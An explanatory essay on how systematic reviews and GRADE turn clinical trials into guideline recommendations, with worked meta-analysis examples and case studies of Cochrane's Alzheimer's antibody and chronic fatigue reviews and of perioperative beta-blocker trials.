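# Clinical guidelines and systematic reviews as ways of getting research into practice, and what AI safety could take from them

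## How studies become recommendations

A clinical practice guideline is a panel's set of recommendations for care, which should rest on a review of the evidence. Ideally this is a systematic review, which finds, appraises and summarises all the research on one question using a method fixed in advance. Doctors need both because nobody can read all the research. Trials of the same drug disagree, some are badly run, and a few are never published. Over several decades, researchers, medical societies and health ministries have developed a routine for turning this research into advice that a doctor with ten minutes per patient can follow.

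Companies that build AI systems also have many studies on how to test models, train them to behave well and monitor them in use. Whether they need something like medicine's routine for turning studies into recommendations depends on what that routine does and how it fails.

Recommendations can get ahead of good evidence or lag behind it, and Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) give an example of each in *GRADE*. For ten years, medical organisations told doctors to encourage hormone replacement therapy after the menopause because they believed it protected the heart. The belief came from observational studies, which compare people who happened to take a treatment with people who did not. Randomised trials, which assign the treatment by chance, later found no protection and perhaps some harm. Expert advice on clot-dissolving drugs, by contrast, lagged a decade behind good trials showing that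 the drugs save lives after a heart attack.

### From a question to a set of trials

Reviewers begin by specifying a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, the first of seven papers in a series in the medical journal *The BMJ*, treats this as the first step in any review. In a hypothetical review of a daily tablet to prevent fractures, the population is people over 70 who live at home, the intervention is the tablet, the comparison is a placebo, and the outcome is a broken bone within three years. Trials in nursing homes fall outside this question, as do trials that measured bone density but didn't count fractures.

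Next, before looking at any results, the reviewers write a protocol that sets out which studies will count and which analyses they will run. Trials differ in dozens of ways, so anyone who looks afterwards for a reason two of them disagree will find one. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) accept such explanations as hypotheses at most. Their chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, is part of the handbook used at Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews.

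The search has to reach beyond journals, because they publish favorable results more often than unfavorable ones. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable; 22 of those were never published and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive. Searching in only one language can also miss trials. One review of a drug class for chronic hives found that 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese. Even so, Guyatt and colleagues do not ask every team to search every registry and every language, since most such searches find little.

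Two people usually screen the studies independently. They check each title and abstract against the rules in the protocol, then the full text of the studies that pass.

The reviewers then appraise each remaining trial for bias, meaning anything that systematically pushes its result away from the truth. They ask whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee who would get the drug, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking it, how many people dropped out, and whether the investigators reported the outcomes they had promised to. The risk of bias depends on the outcome being measured. An assessor who knows which patients took the drug may skew a quality-of-life score but is unlikely to miscount deaths. The risk also depends on the disease. In a heart failure trial, doctors who know which patients are on placebo can compensate by giving them other potent drugs, but in multiple sclerosis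 they have few such drugs to give.

A review of steroids for pneumonia, cited by Guyatt and colleagues, shows how much the risk of bias can matter. Steroids shortened the hospital stay by 4.4 days in the trials at high risk of bias, but by one day in those at low risk. The reviewers based their estimate on the low-risk trials alone.

### Pooling the results

Reviewers calculate an average only at this stage, and only if the trials are similar enough for it to mean something. They do this through meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies into one estimate. Deeks and colleagues head the first part of their chapter on statistics "Do not start here!" and remind reviewers that a systematic review need not include a meta-analysis.

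Suppose three sound trials of the fracture tablet turn up. Each reports a risk ratio, the risk of a fracture on the tablet divided by the risk on placebo, so that 0.70 means a risk 30% lower. Each also has a standard error, which measures how far chance alone could have moved the result. Reviewers analyse ratios on a logarithmic scale, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, explain; on that scale a halving and a doubling of risk lie equally far from no effect. The most common method, the inverse-variance method, takes a weighted average:

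pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, where Wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here Yᵢ is the log risk ratio from trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error. A trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

| Trial | Risk ratio | Log of ratio | Standard error | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.357 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 31% |
| B | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 55% |
| C | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.30 | 11.1 | 14% |

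The weights add up to 80.6, and the weighted average of the logs is −0.304, which converts back to a risk ratio of about 0.74. The standard error of the pooled log is 1/√80.6, or 0.111. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.92, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data.

None of the three trials on its own rules out the possibility that the tablet has no effect, but their combined result does. Trial A's confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 1.04, and the intervals of the other two trials also include 1, the value that means no effect.

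A patient can't learn much from a ratio without knowing the starting risk. If 100 in every 1,000 people on placebo break a bone, about 74 will on the tablet, which is 26 fewer (interval 8 to 41 fewer). In a healthier group where only 10 in 1,000 break a bone, the same ratio means the tablet prevents fewer than three breaks per 1,000 people.

All of this uses the fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. The random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between trials, usually following a bell curve, and estimates the centre of that curve. It adds the estimated variance between trials, τ², to each trial's own variance, SEᵢ², so each trial's weight becomes 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²).

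Reviewers check the trials for heterogeneity, which means differences between studies larger than chance would produce. The usual measure, I², starts from Q, the weighted sum of each trial's squared distance from the pooled result. If the trials differed only by chance, Q should be close to df, the number of trials minus one. I² is the share of Q that exceeds df, (Q − df)/Q, and reviewers report negative values as zero. For the three fracture trials, Q is 0.84 and df is 2, so I² is 0% and the two models give the same answer.

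If trial B had found a ratio of 1.10, Q would be 5.15 and I² 61%, and the fixed-effect and random-effects estimates would no longer agree. The fixed-effect estimate would be 0.88, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.09. A standard random-effects calculation, the DerSimonian and Laird method, would give 0.81, with a wider interval of 0.56 to 1.19. The random-effects estimate is closer to the small trials' results because adding the same τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal, raising trial C's share from 14% to 24%. Deeks and colleagues warn that the random-effects model makes bias worse if the small trials are also the biased ones.

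Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide in which an I² below 40% might not matter and one above 75% is considerable, with overlapping bands between. They also caution that I² is very uncertain when there are few trials, so an I² of 0% from three trials is only weak evidence that effects are consistent. A random-effects confidence interval covers uncertainty about the average effect, not how widely effects vary. To show that variation, reviewers can add a prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would fall, though Deeks and colleagues recommend it only with about five trials or more.

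### Rating certainty with GRADE

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. Three badly run trials can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number, so reviewers also rate the certainty of evidence, which is how confident they are that the true effect lies close to the estimate. The most widely used system for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). By 2008 more than 25 organisations had adopted it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane. Its developers then refined it over many years and many papers, and Guyatt (2025) concedes in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that the guidance had become badly organised and partly out of date. The seven Core GRADE papers are meant to fix these problems.

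GRADE has four levels of certainty. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence on each outcome separately, so a single review may contain high-certainty evidence on fractures and low-certainty evidence on side effects.

| Level | Meaning in the 2008 paper | Suggested wording in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | More research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
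| Moderate | More research is likely to affect confidence and may change the estimate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | More research is very likely to affect confidence and is likely to change the estimate | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain | Reviewers are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

Evidence from randomised trials starts out rated high, and evidence from observational studies starts out rated low. People who choose a treatment tend to differ from those who don't in wealth, health or caution, and statistical adjustment never fully removes the effect of these differences.

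Five problems can lower the rating of the evidence, each by one level or sometimes two. Risk of bias matters when weaker trials dominate the evidence, and Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 55% or 65% of the weight in the pooled result. Inconsistency is unexplained variation in results between studies. Indirectness means that the people, intervention or outcome studied differ from those the decision concerns. Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide to support a clear conclusion. Publication bias means that unfavourable trials may be missing, which reviewers should suspect when all the available trials are small and a manufacturer paid for most of them.

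The original system had three reasons to raise a rating, which apply in practice to observational studies. The first is a very large effect. Under Core GRADE, reviewers consider adding one level when the risk more than doubles or falls by more than half, and two levels when it rises more than fivefold or falls below a fifth. Studies of babies who sleep on their fronts found odds of sudden infant death about 4.5 times as high as in babies who sleep on their backs, enough for one level. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead. For example, several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but the cause turned out to be that heavy coffee drinkers also smoked. The third is that an effect appears even though every plausible bias would have shrunk it. GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*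 still includes this reason among the official criteria, but Core GRADE drops it.

The evidence for the fracture tablet starts with a grade of high, and the reviewers don't lower it for bias because the three trials hid the allocation, blinded everyone and lost few patients. Their results agree, and the trials enrolled the right people and counted actual fractures. Three trials are too few for the usual statistical checks on publication bias, which need about ten. The reviewers see no other sign of missing trials, so they record publication bias as undetected.

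Imprecision takes more thought. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ask reviewers to first specify the claim whose certainty they are rating. If the claim is only that the tablet prevents some fractures, the evidence stays at high because the interval of 8 to 41 fewer per 1,000 excludes zero. If the claim is that the benefit is large enough to matter, someone has to name the smallest difference patients would care about. With a threshold of 10 fewer fractures per 1,000, the rating drops to moderate because the interval extends down to 8. With a threshold of 5, the rating stays high.

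Suppose instead that the same three ratios came from poor trials. Recruiters could tell in advance who would get the tablet, a third of the patients dropped out, and the events counted were bone density readings below a set cut-off. Bone density is a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of something patients care about. Surrogates have a poor record. American regulators licensed encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. A randomised trial then showed that they made sudden death more common. Guyatt and colleagues believe that proper attention to the weakness of the evidence would have saved thousands of lives.

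The tablet's evidence still starts at high because the trials were randomised. It loses one level for bias because the pooled result comes entirely from poor trials. The deduction for using a surrogate depends on how well changes in the surrogate predict changes in the real outcome. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) would take off two levels for trials in end-stage kidney disease that measure only calcium and phosphate, but perhaps one for trials that measure bone density. One level seems fair here too, which leaves the evidence at low. Reviewers who apply the ratio to fractures and require a benefit of at least 10 per 1,000 would take off another level for imprecision and rate the evidence very low, although the pooled ratio is still 0.74.

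### From certainty to a recommendation

A grade is still not advice. Reviewers pass their results to a guideline panel, usually clinicians and methodologists and sometimes patients, and the panel decides what doctors should do. (Who sits on it, and who pays them, matters enough that several bodies have written standards for panels.)

Under GRADE, a panel can make a strong or a conditional recommendation. Nearly everyone should follow a strong recommendation. Whether to follow a conditional one, which the 2008 papers call weak, depends on circumstances and preferences. According to *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008), doctors can expect most informed patients to accept a strong recommendation, but with a weak one they have to find out what the individual patient values.

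*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) puts benefits and harms, certainty, and patients' values first. It adds cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness when the panel advises a whole population. Suppose the sound trials also showed that the tablet causes 2 serious stomach bleeds per 1,000 people, against 26 fractures prevented, and that it costs pennies. Most people would take it, so the panel can recommend it strongly. If it instead caused 15 bleeds per 1,000 and required a monthly blood test, some patients would take it and others would refuse, so the recommendation would become conditional even though the evidence on fractures had not changed. A health ministry might also hesitate if patients needed a bone scan before starting the tablet and most rural clinics had no scanner.

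Good evidence can lead to a weak recommendation, as it does with warfarin. High-quality trials show that staying on the drug lowers the risk of another clot in patients who have had one unexplained clot in a deep vein. It also increases bleeding and is inconvenient to take. Guyatt and colleagues conclude that a panel should make only a weak recommendation, because sensible patients will make different choices.

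Guyatt and colleagues argue that low-quality evidence can sometimes justify a strong recommendation. They defend one for giving paracetamol instead of aspirin to children with chickenpox who need something for pain and fever. Low-quality evidence from observational studies had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver. Paracetamol works about as well as aspirin, so the children who took it would have lost nothing if the link turned out to be false.

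Panels can abuse this reasoning, and under GRADE low certainty normally leads to conditional advice. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, guidance from a software platform for writing guidelines, allows five kinds of exception, including one for a treatment that may save lives in a life-threatening illness. In all five, the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Hormone replacement therapy would have failed that test, because doctors were urging healthy women to take a drug for years at a time and an error could harm them.

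### Disagreement between raters

Two competent teams can follow all these steps on the same trials and reach different grades. Critics of GRADE have made this point, and much of the evidence for it comes from GRADE's own developers. *Core GRADE 4* reports that studies have found low agreement between people who use RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging bias in trials. There is also no settled rule for how many flaws make a study unsound. A review of stomach-protecting drugs in intensive care marked a trial down for one serious flaw. A review of red meat and heart disease required two flaws out of a possible seven, and a review of antipsychotics and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. They doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk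 of bias turns into actual bias.

The threshold for an important benefit is equally a matter of judgment. Another analysis of steroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. Guyatt and colleagues show that a team using 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference would rate this evidence down, while a team using 5 would not. The choice of threshold depends on how much a small increase in the chance of survival is worth, which statistics can't determine.

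GRADE's defenders do not deny any of this. Guyatt (2011) wrote that the system "does not eliminate the inevitable need for judgments", and SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* makes the standard reply, that a systematic and transparent method lets other people examine those judgements and argue with them. (The defenders are hardly neutral: the authors of the 2008 paper declared that GRADE's success helped their careers.)

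The reply is a good one when the reviewers have written their thresholds down. A doctor who thinks 5 deaths per 1,000 matter can then find the line where the reviewers chose 10, change it and see whether the grade changes, which nobody could do with a committee's unexplained opinion. But this doesn't help a doctor who reads only the word "moderate". One reader responded to *Why Core GRADE is needed* with a letter to *The BMJ*, complaining that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. The rule about poor trials that dominate the evidence ought to prevent that if reviewers recognise the trials as poor, but raters agree least reliably on that judgement. Methodologists have since produced a simpler tool for making it, ROBUST-RCT, which has six core questions, but reviewers have little experience with it so far.

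## Cochrane and its review of Alzheimer's antibodies

Cochrane is the organisation most closely identified with these methods, and it publishes its reviews in a single online database. Many doctors treat them as the final authority on whether a treatment works. But critics have recently asked Cochrane to withdraw a review of Alzheimer's drugs because of the data the reviewers pooled, and a review of exercise for chronic fatigue because of its age.

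### From a register of birth trials to a worldwide network

Archie Cochrane, a British epidemiologist, argued in a 1972 book that health services needed better evidence, above all from randomised trials. In 1979 he complained that his profession had never assembled "a critical summary, adapted periodically" of all the relevant trials. He rated obstetrics the worst specialty at basing its practice on research.

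*The origins, evolution, and future of The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* (Starr, Chalmers and colleagues, 2009) describes what the complaint led to. Iain Chalmers had read the 1972 book and begun to collect reports of trials on pregnancy, birth and newborn care. Staff at a research unit in Oxford turned the collection into a computer register, and more than a hundred contributors used it to write systematic reviews. (Cochrane's logo shows one group of these trials, on steroids for women about to give birth prematurely.) The unit issued the reviews on floppy disks twice a year so that reviewers could add new trials. A reader could watch the pooled estimate move on the screen as the program added each trial.

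Britain's National Health Service then paid for some of the Oxford team to open a Cochrane Centre in October 1992 and spread the method to the rest of medicine. The international Cochrane Collaboration followed a year later. By 2007 more than 17,000 people in over 100 countries were taking part, most of them as volunteers.

Before starting a Cochrane review, a team registers the title, so that two teams don't answer the same question, and publishes a protocol. For most of Cochrane's history, the team sent its finished manuscript to one of several dozen editorial groups, each covering an area of medicine. Drug and device companies may not pay for reviews, and since 2020 at least two-thirds of a review's authors must have no relevant financial ties. Cochrane's database holds one review per question, which its authors are supposed to keep up to date. Hilda Bastian, one of Cochrane's founders,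 argues in PLOS Blogs' *Six Months Later* (2025) that this promise to update is what sets the database apart from an ordinary journal, now that many other groups use the same methods.

In September 2018 Cochrane's governing board expelled Peter Gøtzsche, who had helped to found the organisation and ran its Nordic centre in Copenhagen. The board voted six to five for expulsion, with one abstention. Four board members resigned in protest. Gøtzsche had just co-written an attack on Cochrane's review of HPV vaccines, alleging that the review had missed trials and overlooked harms. His supporters believed the board was punishing dissent. The board said it was acting on a long record of bad behaviour, including his use of Cochrane's name for his personal opinions.

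### Seventeen trials of seven drugs

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. According to one long-standing theory, amyloid build-up sets off the damage that destroys memory, so drug companies have developed antibodies that bind to amyloid and help the body clear it. Patients usually receive the antibodies by infusion every two or four weeks.

In April 2026 Francesco Nonino and ten colleagues published a Cochrane review of these drugs. They asked whether any amyloid-targeting antibody helps people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's, and they accepted only randomised trials that lasted at least a year. They searched for studies up to 7 August 2025 and found 17 such trials, which tested seven drugs in 20,342 participants. The manufacturers paid for all 17 trials, according to Cochrane's public summary, *Are medicines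 (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*.

The table gives the main results at 18 months. ADAS-Cog is a 70-point test of memory and thinking, and CDR-SB is an 18-point rating of dementia severity. A negative difference favours the drugs on both of these, while a positive difference favours them on the scale for daily activities.

| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Pooled result (95% interval) | Certainty |
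|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition (ADAS-Cog) | 13 | 9,895 | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.06), or about 0.85 points | Moderate |
| Dementia severity (CDR-SB) | 9 | 8,053 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00), or about 0.29 points | Low |
| Daily activities (ADCS-ADL) | 3 | 3,478 | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | Moderate |
| Brain swelling on a scan | 11 | 13,595 | 119 per 1,000 against 12 on placebo | Moderate |
| Serious adverse events | 9 | 11,904 | Risk ratio 1.04 (0.94 to 1.16) | High |
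| Deaths | 7 | 9,733 | Risk ratio 1.17 (0.74 to 1.86) | High |

The first three results are standardised mean differences, which are the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores spread. To convert a result back to points, reviewers multiply it by a standard deviation they consider typical, so the answer depends on which one they choose. In an independent appraisal, *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*, Santos and da Silva (2026) calculate that Nonino and colleagues must have used about 7.7 points for ADAS-Cog. With a standard deviation of 6 the benefit would have been 0.66 points, and with 9 it would have been 0.99.

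Nonino and colleagues called the effects on cognition and severity trivial. Their threshold for a difference that matters in dementia was 4 points on ADAS-Cog. Other researchers suggest 2 or 3 points, which is still well above the effect of 0.85. The interval for cognition excludes zero, so the drugs probably have some effect. Cochrane reviewers write "little or no difference" when an effect falls below the threshold, and readers can easily mistake that phrase for "no effect".

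The high rating for deaths is harder to accept. Santos and da Silva object that the interval runs from 26% fewer deaths to 86% more. Few patients died in these trials, so the interval is narrower in absolute terms than it sounds, but it is a poor basis for telling the public flatly that the drugs do not increase deaths.

### The argument over pooling

Within hours of publication, Alzheimer's researchers were complaining that the review averaged results across different drugs. Bart De Strooper of University College London said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease* that mixing failed drugs with successful ones "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". Only two of the 17 trials tested drugs now in use, lecanemab and donanemab. Twelve tested drugs that missed their main goals, according to Applied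 Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), and three tested aducanumab, which its maker later withdrew.

The critics' best evidence is how differently the drugs act on amyloid. Santos and da Silva collected the brain-scan results, measured in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of Alzheimer's disease.

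| Drug | Trials | Amyloid removed (centiloids) | Patients who fell below the cut-off for amyloid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donanemab | 1 | 88 | 80% | Approved |
| Lecanemab | 1 | 59 | 67% | Approved |
| Aducanumab, high dose | 3 | 54 to 64 | 31% to 48% | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| Gantenerumab | 4 | 56 to 66 | 27% to 28% | Never approved |
| Bapineuzumab | 4 | None | – | Never approved |
| Solanezumab | 2 | None | – | Never approved |
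| Crenezumab | 2 | No significant change | – | Never approved |

(The cut-offs and the timing of the scans differ somewhat between trials.)

*Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease* (Tijms, van Harten and colleagues, 2026) compares the review's pooling of trials to testing a vacuum cleaner, a sponge, a mop and a degreaser on different kinds of dirt and concluding that cleaning doesn't work. It also criticises the pooling using the review's own figures for I², a measure of inconsistency between results. I² was 67% for dementia severity and 76.7% for the differences between subgroups, a level at which Cochrane's handbook warns that an average may mislead.

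In *Class-level aggregation obscures clinically relevant heterogeneity in anti-amyloid antibody trials*, Frederiksen, Boada and colleagues (2026) wanted separate analyses for approved and unapproved drugs, and asked Cochrane to consider withdrawing its review. In July, 37 researchers used *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (Snyder, Tampi and colleagues, 2026) to ask Cochrane's editorial board to consider an editorial response, a commissioned reply or a correction to the press materials.

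Nonino and colleagues replied in October, beneath Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), *Letter to the editor*. They pointed out that two of the supposedly irrelevant drugs, gantenerumab and aducanumab, do remove amyloid. They had also run a separate meta-analysis for each of the seven drugs, and all seven results fell below the thresholds. In their view, averaging across the class does not hide any result that would change a doctor's mind.

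The trials of the two approved drugs partly support this. Lecanemab slowed the worsening of dementia by 0.45 points on CDR-SB (interval 0.23 to 0.67). Donanemab slowed it by 0.67 points (0.40 to 0.95) in patients with low or medium levels of tau, another protein involved in the disease. The class average of 0.29 points therefore understates the effects of both drugs, and donanemab's by more than half. But both effects are below the usual threshold on this scale, which is about 1 point for mild cognitive impairment and 2 for mild dementia.

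Supporters of the drugs prefer to express the benefit as a percentage. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that lecanemab slowed decline by 27%. That sounds much better than 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which is the same result. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist who welcomed the review, puts the benefit of these drugs at about 2% of the range of the tests. The thresholds are open to dispute because researchers derived them from drugs that relieve symptoms. A drug that slowed the disease itself might be worth taking for a smaller gain at 18 months.

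It is unclear whether the gain grows after 18 months. Howard told the Science Media Centre that after three years there was no difference between patients who started the approved drugs early and those who started 18 months later. Santos and da Silva cite extension studies in which early starters were still less likely to get worse than late starters, with hazard ratios of 0.70 for lecanemab and 0.73 for donanemab. The manufacturers ran those analyses, and only 464 of the 1,616 patients on lecanemab had reached three years of treatment. Nonino and colleagues agree that the long-term effects are unknown, but they don't accept studies without a control group as evidence of them.

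Many of the critics have taken money from the makers of these drugs. Several of Frederiksen's co-authors declare payments from Eli Lilly, which sells donanemab, or Eisai, which sells lecanemab. None of the Cochrane reviewers declared a commercial conflict, and an Italian regional government paid part of their costs. The critics' payments are a reason to read them carefully, but they don't determine whether the results for seven drugs should be averaged together.

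Pooling only the approved drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, as some critics would like, is also flawed because it selects trials by their results. Regulators approved these drugs because their trials succeeded, and if luck helped either one, the average will overstate the drugs' effect. The Cochrane team couldn't choose its groups without knowing the results either, since the main trials' results were already public when it registered its protocol in 2025.

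Reviewers could instead group the drugs by how much amyloid they remove, which a scan measures separately from memory. That would put aducanumab and gantenerumab with the two approved drugs. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* pools these four, with 7,695 participants, and finds a benefit of 0.42 points on CDR-SB. This is larger than 0.29 but less than half of the lowest threshold. I² was 78%, so results were inconsistent in this narrower group too.

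The failed drugs are also more useful as a comparison than as part of an average. If removing amyloid helps, drugs that remove more of it should help more, and drugs that remove none show what happens at zero. Nonino and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of 14 trials that found no clear relation of this kind, but Santos and da Silva note that its data stop in April 2020, before the main trials of lecanemab and donanemab had reported. The same research group has since added those trials and now estimates a benefit of about 0.06 CDR-SB points for every 10 centiloids removed. At that rate donanemab's 88 centiloids would be worth about half a point. A whole point would take 167 centiloids, far more than the typical patient has to lose. (The estimate assumes that the drugs affect thinking only through amyloid.)

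Nonino and colleagues were right that the benefit is small, and this holds for the approved drugs too. But they also concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to help and that researchers should look elsewhere. That doesn't follow from their average, because eight of the 17 trials tested drugs that removed no amyloid. A research funder deciding whether to back another antibody might reasonably look at the whole class, but a patient offered donanemab needs the figures for that drug, on harm as well as benefit. In donanemab's main trial, 24% of treated patients had brain swelling on a scan, twice the class figure, so the average made the drug look both safer and less effective than it was. Regulators also judge one drug at a time, which partly explains how European and American agencies could approve two drugs from a class that Cochrane dismissed. England's NICE, which advises on what the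 health service should pay for, has so far not recommended either.

Cochrane had already faced a public dispute over a pooled result that showed little effect. In January 2023 it updated a review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. The trials of masks in the community gave a risk ratio of 0.95 for flu-like or Covid-like illness, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.09. Tom Jefferson, the lead author, told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and newspaper columnists wrote that mask mandates had failed. In March Cochrane's editor in chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called this interpretation inaccurate and misleading. The trials had tested whether promoting masks slows infection, many participants had not worn the masks they were given, and the results were inconclusive.

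### The chronic fatigue review

Cochrane's review of exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) includes no evidence later than May 2014. It concludes that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue. Many patients say that exertion makes them worse, sometimes for a long time, and guidelines in the United States, Britain and Germany no longer recommend the treatment.

When Cochrane amended the review in 2019, its editor in chief conceded that the research question and methods dated from 2002 and that the trials used definitions of the illness from the 1990s. She announced a complete update. Cochrane set up an independent advisory group, which included patients, and appointed Bastian to lead it. The pandemic delayed the work, and the project officer left in July 2022. By the middle of 2024, according to Bastian, a new plan was ready for approval, and Cochrane's editors had responded favourably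 to a draft note telling readers that the old review was out of date and that they should not use it.

On 16 December 2024 Cochrane cancelled the update. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that there was too little new research and that the project needed far more resources than a single review normally gets. The lack of money was real, but the lack of new trials is a weaker excuse, because the editor had objected in 2019 to the question and the methods, which a team could have fixed using the old trials.

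Cochrane then added an editorial note to the review and reissued it as a new version dated 2024, although the review had not changed. Databases listed it as an update, and by February 2025 a Wikipedia page described it as "updated in 2024". Cochrane rewrote the note in January and March. Bastian thinks the third version of the note is better than the first, which she read as an endorsement, but it still doesn't make clear how old the evidence is.

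More than 14,000 people have signed a petition asking Cochrane to withdraw the exercise review. Cochrane used to withdraw reviews just because they were out of date, and Retraction Watch counts over 500 reviews, including revised versions, withdrawn or retracted since 2009. In July 2019 Cochrane adopted the rule ordinary journals use, which is to retract a paper only when its errors are so serious that nobody can rely on the findings. Cochrane says the exercise review doesn't meet that test for retraction, and Bastian agrees.

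Bastian still wants Cochrane to update the review or retire it. Her group had also proposed a note warning readers not to use the review, and Cochrane's defence for leaving it out is weak. Cochrane told the group that its policy on editorial notes determined what it could do. But the policy, as quoted on PLOS Blogs, allows notes about the "status or context" of a review, and Bastian found several earlier notes that commented on how current or sound a review was. In reply to another complaint, Cochrane admitted to using "operational discretion". Bastian is involved in the dispute, and Cochrane paid her for some of the work, but the dates and wording of the notes are on record. Researchers still cite the review, 68 times in 2024 according to her Google Scholar search, and some cite it as evidence on treating long Covid.

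### Money and speed

Cochrane blamed the cancellation partly on a lack of capacity, and by then it had lost much of its British income. In March 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds research for the health service, ended its core support for the UK editorial groups, and many of them had to close (Pakenham-Walsh, 2023, a post about *Nature*'s report on the cuts). The year before, Cochrane had begun moving responsibility for editing from the topic groups to a central team, and authors can now submit reviews directly to that team. Bastian writes that in mid-2023 Cochrane also stopped managing replies to criticism centrally, so authors now decide whether to answer.

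Cochrane depends heavily on subscriptions to its library, especially those that governments buy for their whole populations. Ten countries outside the UK had such a deal in 2025, and two of them, New Zealand and Switzerland, have announced they will end theirs. Bastian worries that governments will stop paying for the database if its publisher doesn't keep it current.

In an August 2026 editorial for Cochrane, the new editor in chief, R. Sarkar, argued that producing evidence slowly is as bad as producing it carelessly. The median time from submission to publication fell from 11.9 months in January to 8.6 in July, and the next target is 6 months. Sarkar wants editors to decide earlier and ask for fewer rounds of revision, with some help from AI tools. Sarkar also concedes that some contributors feel shut out by the move to central editing.

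These figures cover only the time between a manuscript's submission and its publication, not the years a published review can go without an update. Bastian and her colleagues found in 2019 that Cochrane's reviews were getting steadily more out of date.

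## Beta-blockers before surgery and the trials behind cardiology guidelines

Some of the trials that cardiologists relied on when writing guidelines on surgery were unsound. This was a worse problem than the one in the dispute over Alzheimer's antibodies, where both sides accepted the trials and argued about how to average them. From 2009 to 2014, the European Society of Cardiology gave its strongest recommendation to starting beta-blockers before certain operations, although a large trial had found in 2008 that the practice increased deaths.

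### Small trials with large effects

About 100 million adults a year have surgery other than heart surgery, and more than a million of them suffer a major heart complication. Giving patients a beta-blocker beforehand seemed a sensible precaution, because an operation releases a surge of adrenaline and related hormones, which raises the heart's need for oxygen. Beta-blockers block these hormones, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure.

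An early trial appeared to support giving beta-blockers before surgery. In *Effect of atenolol on mortality and cardiovascular morbidity after noncardiac surgery*, Mangano, Layug and colleagues (1996) gave the beta-blocker atenolol to 99 patients and a placebo to 101. In the year after they left hospital, 3% of the atenolol group died, compared with 14% of the placebo group. But the analysis left out patients who died before leaving hospital. With those deaths included, the difference at two years would not have been statistically significant.

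The most influential result came from Don Poldermans, a researcher at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, who led a series of studies called DECREASE. *The effect of bisoprolol on perioperative mortality and myocardial infarction* (Poldermans, Boersma and colleagues, 1999) reported the first of them. The team screened 1,351 patients due for major blood vessel surgery to find those with both a cardiac risk factor and an abnormal stress test. They then randomly assigned 59 patients to the beta-blocker bisoprolol plus standard care and 53 to standard care alone. Within 30 days, 18 patients in the standard-care group (34%) had died of cardiac causes or had a heart attack, compared with 2 (3.4%) in the bisoprolol group.

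A tenfold reduction should have made readers suspicious. The trial had no placebo, so doctors knew who was taking the drug, and the result rested on 20 events. The investigators also stopped the trial early because the benefit looked overwhelming. This tends to exaggerate an effect, since a trial is most likely to reach the threshold for stopping when chance has inflated the apparent benefit.

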